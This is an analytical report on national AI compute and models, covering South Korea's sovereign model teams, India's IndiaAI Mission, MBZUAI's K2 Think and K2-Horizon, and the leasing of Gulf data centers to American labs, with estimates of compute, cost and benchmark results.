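Pretraining A.X K1 took a fiftieth of the compute of the frontier-scale yardstick and less than a third of the compute used for the larger Apertus model. SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) says that pretraining took about 73 days, on 1,024 H200s at first and 1,536 after several days. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100 but more memory. Average utilization was therefore about 21% of 16-bit peak speed. The run took at most 2.7 million accelerator-hours, which would cost about $8 million at $3 an hour.

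SK Telecom did not get these chips from the government. CNAS describes them as "self-procured", which may mean rented. The technical report cites Amazon's cloud networking as an example of what limited the run's speed, so at least some of the chips were probably in a commercial data center.

The other teams worked at a similar scale. LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026) gives a total of 1.52 × 10^24 FLOP. The remaining figures in the table are calculated from the parameter and token counts in Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), Upstage's report on Solar Open 2 and SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

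| Model | Date | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K1 (SK Telecom) | January 2026 | 33 billion | 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 1,024–1,536 H200s |
| K-EXAONE (LG) | January 2026 | 23 billion | 11 trillion | 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP | Not stated |
| Solar Open (Upstage) | January 2026 | 12 billion | 19.7 trillion | 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 480 B200s |
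| Solar Open 2 (Upstage) | July 2026 | 15 billion | 12 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | Not stated |
| A.X K2 (SK Telecom) | August 2026 | 33 billion | 8.2 trillion | 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 512 B200s |

JUPITER could complete any of these runs in less than four days at 30% utilization. The newer models from SK Telecom and Upstage used less compute than their predecessors, but A.X K2 scored over 30 percentage points higher than A.X K1 on some tests.

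Motif had 768 B200s, each a little over twice as fast as an H100. They would have performed about 8 × 10^24 FLOP if they had run for the full six months at 30% utilization, so training its model, Motif 3, took less than that. Kan and colleagues estimate that all the compute for Motif 3, including experiments, cost about $15 million.

### The results

The ministry cut Motif in August 2026. The Korean news report *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026) lists the scores.

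| Team | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Of the 40 benchmark points, 25 came from an index by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kim (2026) reports in *Motif Ranks First in ‘AA’ Category in Dokpamo’s Second Evaluation* that Motif 3 scored 47 on it, the highest of the four. That was ten points ahead of Upstage. Motif had fewer than 30 employees and beat two of the country's largest business groups. Kan and colleagues called Motif 3 the best open model from outside China at the time.

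Critics suspected that Motif had tuned its model to the tests. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis, which found no sign of systematic memorization or overfitting, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*. The low marks from users may mean that Motif 3 is less useful in practice than its benchmark scores suggest, but the users knew whose model they were testing and could have favored familiar companies. The experts' marks are weaker evidence of quality because they also covered matters such as future plans and effects on the wider industry.

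The other teams are still far behind the frontier. LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B*, the description published with its second-round model, reports scores of 18.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and 68.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored about 25% and 75% a year earlier, so LG's model is not near-frontier on these tests. Motif 3 has the best claim of the Korean models to be near-frontier, although an index score alone does not establish how many months behind it is.

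Money Today (2026) reports that the ministry itself considers the gap significant and is thinking about a major restructuring of the project. As of early December, the ministry had not chosen the two winners. It originally planned to choose them at the end of 2026, but *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정* (박, 2026) puts the selection in early 2027.

### India's subsidized accelerators

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years. Most of the mission's accelerators belong to private data-center companies, which rent them to approved users, and the government pays up to 40% of the price. By early 2026 the government had signed up about 38,000 accelerators, at an average price of roughly 65 rupees an hour, well under a dollar.

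More than a dozen companies supply these 38,000 chips, in different cities. Yotta, an Indian data-center operator, offered about half of the roughly 18,700 accelerators in the first tender. The 38,000 include chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Google and Amazon. With standard methods, no developer could use all of them for one training run.

The government selected twelve organizations to build models. One of them, the Bengaluru company Sarvam AI, won the use of 4,096 H100s for six months. At 30% utilization, these could perform about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than a team with the latest methods would need to match a year-old frontier model. Sarvam's largest model from early 2026, Sarvam-105B, has about 10 billion active parameters and was trained from scratch on about 12 trillion tokens. That comes to roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP, which all 4,096 chips could perform in a week.

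This comparison exaggerates how much compute was left over. Chips can arrive late, and Sarvam also needed them for a smaller model, post-training and experiments. But the award was about 26 times what the final run required, while the Swiss allocation for Apertus 1.5 was four to five times the compute logged for training. A chip shortage is unlikely to be the main reason India's largest early run was smaller than any of the Korean ones.

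### How much know-how is worth

Engineers who use chips inefficiently need more of them, as SK Telecom's work on A.X K1 shows. The company's first way of dividing the model among the accelerators produced only 95 trillion operations a second on each. A division better suited to the network raised this to 261 trillion, and smaller improvements brought it to 302 trillion. Together the changes had the same effect as tripling the number of chips. The speed was still below the 384 trillion in the original plan, so the company had to add 512 accelerators to finish on time.

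Methods and data also affect how good a model is for a given amount of compute. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, the larger Apertus 1.5 scored 21.7% when reasoning at length, while SK Telecom reports 89.8% for A.X K1. The Korean model came out nine months earlier and used less than a third of the compute, so compute cannot explain Apertus's lower score. A.X K1 does look better on mathematics than on broader knowledge tests, and its post-training included 4.6 million examples with written-out reasoning.

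LG's experience points the same way. Woohyung Lim, co-head of LG AI Research, called a much larger model strategically necessary because small models alone could not close the gap with the big foreign companies (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것*). K-EXAONE 2.0 has 750 billion parameters, up from 236 billion in the first version. It is much better at fixing software and finding facts in long documents, but its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, fell from 83.8% to 83.5%. LG came last of the four teams on benchmarks in the second round. Lim argues that slower gains were to be expected at this stage and that the experience will lead to better results later, which should be visible in the third round.

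Some of this know-how takes little compute to acquire. Upstage tested its new design on a small model with about 1 billion active parameters. The new design reached a given score on a knowledge test after 210 billion tokens, while the old one needed 671 billion. The longer run took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.4% of the compute for Solar Open 2. The gain may shrink or grow in a large model, and it was smaller on a second test, where the old design needed 1.8 times as many tokens. Still, a team with a few hundred accelerators can run many such experiments.

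Published recipes further shorten the time a newcomer needs to learn. SK Telecom used other researchers' formulas to choose A.X K1's size and learning rate, and based its estimate of training speed on a DeepSeek report. It combined two published reinforcement learning methods for the last stage of training. Nvidia's public collection of web text was the largest single source of English for A.X K2. With help from published work, SK Telecom developed A.X K1 in about four months. This is strong evidence that a newcomer need not spend years rediscovering how to train a large model, although the public recipes omit the leading American companies' secret methods.

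### The supply of Korean text

Korean makes up only about 0.8% of indexed web content, according to Upstage. SK Telecom reports that the main stage of training for A.X K2 used 40% of its roughly 9.1 trillion tokens of English web text and 82% of the 1.37 trillion tokens of Korean web text from its own crawl. A bigger run could use much more good English text, but SK Telecom would soon have to repeat the Korean text or find other sources.

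Upstage made up for a shortage of text by having open models write more. Solar Open's training data included 4.5 trillion synthetic tokens, and the synthetic share reached 64% in later phases. This approach partly replaces the need for existing text with a need for compute. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 20 billion active parameters would need about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP to generate 4.5 trillion tokens, or about an eighth of the compute used to train Solar Open. The approach also requires a good model to write the text, which for most countries will be a foreign one.

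Training on more Korean text does not guarantee the best results in Korean. On KMMLU-Pro, which uses questions from South Korea's professional licensing exams, LG AI Research reports 69.1% for K-EXAONE 2.0 and 80.5% for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a Chinese model with more than twice as many parameters. By contrast, Upstage and SK Telecom each report that their models outscored the others they tested in Korean. National data seems to help a well-trained model in the national language, but not to make up for weaker general ability.

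This problem is harder for India, which has 22 officially recognized languages and little web text in most of them. India has set up AIKosha, a public platform for sharing datasets, which CNAS cites as an example of a sovereign data project. A shortage of local text mainly limits how well a model handles local languages. It limits reasoning, programming and science much less, because a national team can train for these on the same English text and code as everyone else.

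### How many people it takes

Leading researchers are concentrated in very few countries. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers at NeurIPS 2022, a major AI conference, and found that about 57% of the most elite group worked in the United States and 12% in China. These figures are old and miss people whose employers do not let them publish. They also measure excellence in research, not the ability to run a large training job.

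The Korean teams were small. SK Telecom names 60 contributors to A.X K1, and Motif had fewer than 30 employees when it built its model. Almost any country with good technical universities has that many capable engineers, but experience is scarcer. Naver, LG and SK Telecom had pretrained language models before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and Motif came out of a company that makes software for AI clusters.

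Small teams can also lose people quickly. Ten of the 60 people named in the A.X K1 report had a different affiliation by the time it came out, only months after the work began. Some may have been interns or have moved within the same business group, so this does not prove a brain drain. Money may not bring people in quickly either, since four of the five teams declined the government's offer to pay for foreign recruits. Kan and colleagues fear that Motif could now leave the country to find capital and compute.

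### When chips become the limit

The Korean developers say they need more chips. LG AI Research blames shortages of accelerators and data centers for the small size of its earlier models, and SK Telecom attributes A.X K1's weaker results in programming and long documents mainly to its smaller compute budget. Companies that receive government chips have a reason to say this, but the amount of training data they left unused supports their claim. SK Telecom had collected about 16.2 trillion tokens for A.X K2 but had the time and compute to train on only half of them. Upstage likewise cut a pool of 20 trillion tokens to 10 trillion, though partly to improve quality.

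The most capable Chinese laboratories make the same complaint. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that bans on exporting advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. In late 2025, DeepSeek said its V3.2 model had narrower knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. DeepSeek already had an excellent team and methods that other developers copy, so chips were the main thing it lacked. Its experience is weak evidence about what limits a country that has yet to build such a team.

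South Korea is now close to DeepSeek's position. At the speed SK Telecom reached with A.X K2, its 512 B200s would need about two years to perform 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, the estimated amount needed to match a year-old frontier model. For the third round, the government promised about 1,000 accelerators, worth about 40 billion won per team over six months. It is unclear from the announcement whether each team gets 1,000 or all three share them. At 1,400 won to the dollar, the price would be a plausible $6.50 per accelerator-hour if each team gets 1,000 and almost $20 if they share, so 1,000 each is more likely. If the accelerators are B200s and run as fast as SK Telecom's, each team could perform about 8 × 10^24 FLOP in the six months, roughly half of what it needs to match a year-old frontier model.

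South Korea may build far larger sites. In July 2026 it announced plans for 8.4 gigawatts of data centers by 2029, although Kan and colleagues expect the owners to sell much of the capacity to Anthropic or OpenAI. Even a small share would give the Korean teams ten times the compute they have now, and they have shown they could use it. The same increase would help a team like Apertus's less, because its main problem was not a shortage of compute.

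## The UAE's K2 Think: reinforcement learning on an open model

The Korean teams spent months of computing time on pretraining, which a state can skip by starting from an open-weight model. In September 2025 the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi did this with K2 Think, a model for mathematics, programming and science. It built the model on Qwen2.5-32B, which the Chinese company Alibaba had released a year earlier. K2 Think is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2.

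### How reinforcement learning with checkable rewards works

A program can check the answers to some questions, such as a sum with one right result or a coding task with automatic tests. In each training step, the model writes several answers to each question in a batch, and the program gives each answer a 1 if it passes and a 0 if it fails. MBZUAI used an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each answer with the others to the same question:

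advantage of an answer = (its score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

If 4 of 16 answers pass, each correct one has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

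The model therefore has to answer a question correctly some of the time before it can improve on that question. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 16 passes is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance, it is under 2%. An untrained network would almost never produce a correct answer, so the method needs a pretrained model, but a team can use one that someone else pretrained as long as it has the parameters.

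The cost is low because the model processes far fewer tokens than in pretraining. K2 Think's reinforcement learning used about 92,000 questions. Suppose that the model wrote 16 answers to each and that every answer ran to 32,000 tokens, which makes 47 billion tokens in all. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter and learning from it about six, so one pass through the questions would take

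8 × 32 billion × 47 billion ≈ 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP

Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5 on about 18 trillion tokens, which took 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP for the 32-billion-parameter version. The reinforcement learning would add about a third of one percent to that total. Its share of accelerator time would be larger, because chips usually run well below their peak speed when generating text.

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a paper from an Indian project, lists about 35,000 H200 accelerator-hours for continuing the pretraining of an existing model, 17,000 for fine-tuning it on example answers, and only 763 for the final reinforcement learning run. At $3 an hour, the listed compute would cost about $160,000. The whole project cost more, because the list excludes tests, retries and discarded runs.

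### K2 Think's recipe and the dispute over its scores

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025) describe three stages in *K2-Think*. They first fine-tuned Qwen on long worked solutions written by another reasoning model, which brought its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition to about 79%. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 86%. The third stage adds outside models while K2 Think is answering a question. One drafts a plan, K2 Think writes three answers, and another model picks the best. With their help, it scored 91%.

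Cheng and colleagues' main claim was that a model with 32 billion parameters could match or beat much larger ones at mathematics. They based this on K2 Think's average score over four sets of competition problems, which was higher than the averages for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V3.1. The National's *UAE’s MBZUAI launches K2 Think, a smaller AI system to rival OpenAI* (2025) noted that the university did not claim to match the strongest systems in every area.

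Researchers at ETH Zurich published a critique within days. They objected that K2 Think's training data contained some of the test problems and that the average gave one test too much weight. They also argued that the comparison was uneven, because K2 Think used three answers per problem and outside help while the other models gave only one answer, and some of those models had not been run at their best settings.

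Cheng and colleagues published enough scores to check the objections about helpers and weighting. The Omni-MATH-HARD test supplies 173 of the 263 questions, so it accounts for about two-thirds of the weight in the average.

| Average over four mathematics tests | K2 Think | K2 Think without helpers | GPT-OSS 120B | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted by number of questions | 68.0 | 63.6 | 67.2 | 64.4 | 80.2 |
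| Each test counted equally | 76.6 | 71.8 | 78.5 | 77.8 | 88.1 |

K2 Think loses its lead over both larger open-weight models if the helpers are removed or if each test counts equally. The objection about training data is the most serious, because it concerns the test with the most weight. Even so, K2 Think without helpers scored 78% on AIME 2025, a competition held after Alibaba released Qwen2.5. It was a good mathematics model for its size but a narrow one, scoring 10% on Humanity's Last Exam against 29% for GPT-5.

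MBZUAI does not appear to have answered the critique directly, but its next release addressed some of the same points. *K2 Think V2* (2026) reports that the team removed the main benchmarks' questions from its training data and had Artificial Analysis test the model independently.

### The move to MBZUAI's own base models

K2 Think V2, from January 2026, is built on K2-V2 instead of Qwen. MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) pretrained K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model, from scratch. It is the same model that appeared in the comparison with Apertus. In September 2026 the institute released K2-Horizon, a family of six models, the largest with 375 billion parameters.

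| | K2 Think | K2 Think V2 | K2-Horizon (largest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | September 2025 | January 2026 | September 2026 |
| Developer of the base | Alibaba | MBZUAI | MBZUAI |
| Active parameters | 32 billion | 70 billion | 23 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 18 trillion | 12 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Pretraining compute | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP |

A base model from an Emirati university may not have been trained in the Emirates, since developers can rent accelerators abroad. MBZUAI calls K2 Think V2 "fully sovereign", which is true of its parameters but less true of its data. According to the K2 Team's *K2-V2* (2025), a small model from the French company Mistral generated about 950 billion words of the pretraining text. Some of the science questions used for reinforcement learning came from an Nvidia dataset.

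The second K2 Think used about 250 steps of reinforcement learning. MBZUAI reports that this raised K2-V2's score on the Artificial Analysis index by four points. Much of the gain came from better use of long documents and less guessing. When the model did not answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance 52% of the time, down from 89%. Artificial Analysis' *K2 Think V2* rates the model at 11 on the current index, compared with a median of 8 for open-weight models of similar size.

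The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a more elaborate approach. The team used reinforcement learning to train five copies of the largest model, one each for search, office work, tool use, science and following instructions. It then merged the copies by combining their parameters, which took minutes, and fine-tuned the result. Reinforcement learning took 4.7 days and fine-tuning took 8.6 days.

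The engineers had more trouble with pretraining. The model's error jumped so often that they went back to an earlier saved version 40 times. At one point they restarted the run from the same place more than 40 times, and got past it only by going back to an even earlier version. A team that starts from a finished base model avoids these problems but gets no practice in dealing with them.

The next table compares K2-Horizon with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and GPT-5.6 Terra, a closed model from OpenAI, using figures from IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*. It also compares K2-Horizon with GPT-5, using measurements by Cheng and colleagues.

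| Test (scores in percent) | K2-Horizon | GPT-5 | GLM 5.2 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 32.0 | 28.6 | 41.1 | 38.5 |
| Advanced science (GPQA Diamond) | 87.3 | 86.0 | 89.5 | 89.6 |
| Research-level physics (CritPt) | 8.6 | – | 20.9 | 22.9 |
| Work in a computer terminal (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 70.2 | – | 77.9 | 75.7 |
| Using software tools (Toolathlon Verified) | 65.3 | – | 59.9 | 64.8 |

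K2-Horizon came out about thirteen months after GPT-5 and scores slightly higher on the two tests they have in common. That puts it roughly a year behind the frontier on those tests, at the edge of what counts as near-frontier. It is closer to the frontier at using tools and much further behind at physics.

This is better evidence for the optimists than anything from Switzerland or Britain. K2-Horizon's pretraining used a fiftieth of the compute in the frontier-scale yardstick, and only about an eighth of the 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP that earlier calculations gave for matching a year-old frontier model. Synthetic data may explain part of the difference. Language models wrote about 10 trillion tokens of the pretraining text, and a newcomer that trains on text from strong models gets some of the benefit of the compute used to train those models.

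### Adapting the best open-weight model

Most governments could get a stronger model than K2-Horizon by downloading one. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Any state with the necessary hardware can therefore run a near-frontier model.

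The gap in a particular field can be larger than the average gap. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American government test of the earlier Kimi K3 on hacking tasks. On a simulated company network with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached between 28 and 29. On another test, the best closed models took full control of the target software in about 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so in none. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have had all of that advantage.

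If Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same 2.8 trillion parameters as Kimi K3, the memory it needs depends on the number of bytes per parameter. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory.

| Task | Bytes per parameter | Memory | Minimum number of H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the model at 4-bit precision | 0.5 | 1.4 terabytes | 10 |
| Hold it at 8-bit precision | 1 | 2.8 terabytes | 20 |
| Hold it at 16-bit precision | 2 | 5.6 terabytes | 40 |
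| Train all its parameters | 16 | 44.8 terabytes | 318 |

Training takes so much more memory because the software stores several numbers for every parameter. With the precision settings MBZUAI used for K2-Horizon, the parameter itself takes four bytes, its latest adjustment takes another four, and two running averages that steady the learning take eight together.

These minimums leave no room for the work itself. Serving many users takes memory for their conversations, which helps explain why Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3. Training needs memory for intermediate results, and doubling the minimum to about 640 H200s would be a reasonable allowance. Reinforcement learning also needs copies of the model to generate answers. Four copies on 64 accelerators each would bring the total to about 900.

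A large national cluster has that many chips to spare. The government cloud in Abu Dhabi has more than 4,000 Blackwell chips, according to CNAS, and each has more memory than an H200. JUPITER's GH200s have less memory than an H200, so the job would take about 1,300 of them, slightly more than 5% of the machine. A smaller center could freeze the original parameters and train a small set of added ones, which takes only a little more memory than holding the model.

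The computing time is modest too. If about 100 billion parameters are active for each token, a run of 47 billion tokens, as in the K2 Think example, would take 3.8 × 10^22 FLOP. At a low utilization of 10%, 640 H200s would finish in about a week. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports pretraining a much smaller predecessor, with 32 billion active parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens. That pretraining took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 80 times as much as the 47-billion-token run.

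### How far reinforcement learning can take a base model

How much a government gains from that week depends on whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it can already do. Researchers test this by letting a model try each problem many times and counting the problems it solves at least once. If training only improves reliability, the base model should solve as many problems as the trained one, given enough attempts.

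The fine-tuned version of K2 Think solved about 93% of the AIME 2024 problems within 128 attempts. Its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, kept improving with more attempts but stayed well below that, so post-training extended what the model could solve. But Cheng and colleagues made this comparison before reinforcement learning began, so the gain came from imitating another model's solutions.

The K2 Think team also ran the same reinforcement learning on both the original Qwen model and the version fine-tuned on worked solutions. It improved the original model's AIME 2024 score by nearly 40%, but the fine-tuned model's by only about 5%. The team suspects that heavy fine-tuning had left the model less able to try new approaches. The fine-tuned model still scored much higher after reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning alone had not made up for the lack of worked solutions.

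Gains from reinforcement learning are hard to measure on Qwen2.5. Wu, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that many reported gains are unreliable because of data contamination, in which the model has already seen test questions in pretraining. Some researchers had found that random rewards improved its scores. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so any real improvement must come from something the model already knew. Other gains may come from errors in measuring the model's score before training. In one dispute over random rewards, two groups put the same Qwen model's starting score at 49% and 64%.

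K2-Horizon gives more recent evidence that earlier stages supply much of the ability. Before any reinforcement learning, the largest model scored 92.5% on AIME 2026 and 84.9% on GPQA Diamond. All the later training raised the GPQA score by only about two points, although most of it was for agentic work rather than science. The K2 Team had put reasoning examples and records of agents at work into the earlier stages, so those stages covered some of what other developers leave to post-training.

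The leading companies' results suggest that reinforcement learning can do much more when it runs for longer. For example, OpenAI's o1 was a large improvement on GPT-4o with almost no change in pretraining loss. A plausible mechanism is that training makes a model reliable at hard tasks it could solve only occasionally, which brings somewhat harder tasks within reach. But closed developers publish too little for outsiders to separate the effect of longer reinforcement learning from the effects of better data and imitation of stronger models.

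Longer training removes much of the cost advantage. OpenAI said in 2025 that o3 had used about ten times as much training compute as o1, and xAI presented Grok 4 as having used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. DeepSeek reported that post-training V3.2 cost more than a tenth as much as pretraining it. If reinforcement learning made up half of a 10^26 FLOP total, it alone would take 10,000 H100s about 195 days at 30% utilization. A national team would also need tasks to train on, which for K2-Horizon included search engines, isolated computers and simulated customers, each with a way to check the result.

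On this evidence, a week of reinforcement learning can make a strong open-weight model better at a ministry's own tasks, provided someone can write tests to check its answers. It is unlikely to close a three-month gap with companies that spend thousands of times as much on the same method.

### If open releases stop

Most national model projects adapt a foreign base model, so their quality depends on what Moonshot, Alibaba, Meta and a few others choose to publish. These companies could keep their best models closed, or their governments could forbid publication. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to obtain licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski consider open-weight models a more capable safeguard against such decisions than many people assume, but also more politically exposed.

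A government would keep the models it had already downloaded. If the frontier kept advancing at the same pace, a model three months behind would be a year behind after nine months, and no longer near-frontier. Further reinforcement learning could slow the decline, particularly on tasks with clear answers. But fine-tuning data would become harder to improve, because the strongest models that could legally and cheaply generate it would also be aging.

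States would then differ in whether they could make a base model. MBZUAI has pretrained two large ones and could continue, though without new models from abroad to learn from. A country that had only fine-tuned Llama or Qwen would have to learn pretraining first, with whatever chips it had. K2-Horizon would help somewhat, because the K2 Team released 21.6 terabytes of training data, the code and 380 intermediate versions of the models. With that data, comparable engineering and a cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 30% utilization, a country could repeat the pretraining of the 375-billion-parameter model in about eight days, producing a model as good as MBZUAI's was in September 2026.

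## The Gulf: national data centers leased to American labs

The UAE, where MBZUAI is based, will soon host far more than the 10,000 accelerators in that example, mainly for American companies. In May 2025 the Emirati and American governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. A week later OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that will be the first part of the campus. Saudi Arabia is making similar deals through Humain, a state-backed AI company. Chips at these sites add to the Gulf's share of the world's compute, but they give a host country training capacity only if its own developers can use them.

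### Stargate UAE in December 2026

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the Emirati national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, which leads the project. According to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), an official statement, G42 builds the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, and Nvidia supplies GB300 accelerators. OpenAI is presumably also the main tenant, although the partners do not appear to have published a lease. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, puts the cost of the 1-gigawatt cluster at $30 billion.

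The partners planned to have the first 200 megawatts running in 2026. On 8 December, Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* that the two buildings for this stage were complete. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that the site was only then entering commissioning, the testing before normal operation. Work on the next phase was just starting. The cluster therefore had no confirmed working capacity in early December.

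The number of chips on site is also unclear. Soliman's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that in November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 GB300s. The wording doesn't make clear whether that limit applies to each company or to both together. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a new American rule let G42 buy as many as it wants. Neither G42 nor Nvidia appears to have announced how many have arrived.

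Il Foglio estimates that the full 5-gigawatt campus could hold 2.5 million accelerators, or one for every 2 kilowatts. At that rate, the first 200 megawatts could power about 100,000 GB300s. A GB300 is about as fast as a GB200 in 16-bit training, so the first stage would roughly equal OpenAI's Abilene site at the end of 2025.

There is no official figure for the share of the campus's computing set aside for local use. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) says the computing is reserved for large American cloud companies and "approved cloud service providers". G42's own cloud business could qualify as one of these providers, so the wording does not exclude Emirati users. As a rough comparison, Qatar can import up to 300,000 AI chips through 2028, with 100,000 for the local company Qai and the rest for American-run data centers, according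 to iFynx's *Qatar’s 300,000 AI Chips* (2026).

The table shows what Emirati developers could do with different shares of the first 200 megawatts, at 30% utilization.

| Local share | Size in H100s | Time to match a year-old frontier model | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 250,000 | Under 3 days | 16 days |
| A third, as in Qatar | 83,000 | 8 days | 47 days |
| A tenth | 25,000 | 26 days | 156 days |
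| A hundredth | 2,500 | 260 days | More than 4 years |

A tenth of the first stage would be slightly larger than JUPITER. The Emirates could therefore gain a lot of training capacity from a small share, as long as G42 kept it as one tightly coupled cluster instead of renting it out in small pieces.

### Four kinds of control

Hosting a data center gives a country some kinds of control over it but not others. Whoever controls the building and its power can shut the site down or refuse to expand it. Controlling the chips means deciding who may install, repair, move and replace them. Controlling the workload means choosing which jobs run, including whether to train a model at all. Whoever controls the weights, the parameters of the finished model, can keep running and modifying the model after the lease ends.

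Owning the building and even the chips is neither necessary nor sufficient for a country to get a model. SK Telecom, for example, controls the weights of A.X K1 even though it probably rented at least some of the chips for it.

| Control over | Stargate UAE | Humain's planned site with xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Building and power | G42 | Humain and xAI, in unpublished proportions |
| Chips | Owner not public; Washington decides who may receive them | Owner not public; Washington decides who may receive them |
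| Workload | OpenAI and Oracle, as operators | Probably xAI |
| Model weights | Probably OpenAI, for the models it trains or runs there | Probably xAI, for the models it trains or runs there |

The last row is an inference from normal computing rentals, in which the customer usually keeps the models it trains. The contracts could include exceptions, such as a special version of a model for the host government, but neither country has announced an exception that would give it the weights.

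G42 may also lose some control of the building. Its right to receive chips without a license expires on 6 April 2027 unless it becomes an American company or gets a new approval. Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that G42 is considering selling shares to American investors. If it sold enough of them, Americans would partly own the landlord as well as the tenant, though the Emirati state would still control the courts, police and power grid.

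### Humain's deals in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, owns Humain, and the oil company Aramco has a 49% stake. Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts of computing capacity and wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

Humain's best-known American partner is xAI. In November 2025, Elon Musk announced plans with Humain for a 500-megawatt data center that would use Nvidia chips. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, notes that on the day of the export authorization, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. Hours later, Washington authorized 35,000, about 6% of that number. Latitude Media reported that the xAI site was still under construction in the spring of 2026. xAI and Humain do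 not appear to have published their contract or announced an opening since.

Humain's other deals also involve foreign customers. In October 2026 it announced a program with Nvidia for about 27,000 accelerators and up to 84 megawatts, starting in the last quarter of the year. Of this, 50 megawatts are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). If the accelerators are spread evenly over the 84 megawatts, the remaining 34 megawatts would power about 11,000 of them. If each matched a GB300's speed, they would equal about 27,000 H100s, again slightly more than JUPITER, although Humain may rent those out as well.

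The same month, the cloud company Nebius became the first customer for a separate Humain campus at Neom, on the Red Sea coast (Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026)). Humain and the developer DataVolt have also begun building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt site at Neom (MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026)).

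Humain's borrowing suggests it sees itself largely as a landlord. In November a state infrastructure fund agreed to lend it up to $293 million for accelerators drawing about 25 megawatts, and up to $373 million for grid connections that could support 1 gigawatt. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) interprets this as a bet that power connections will become scarcer than chips, and that whoever controls them will set the terms for everyone else.

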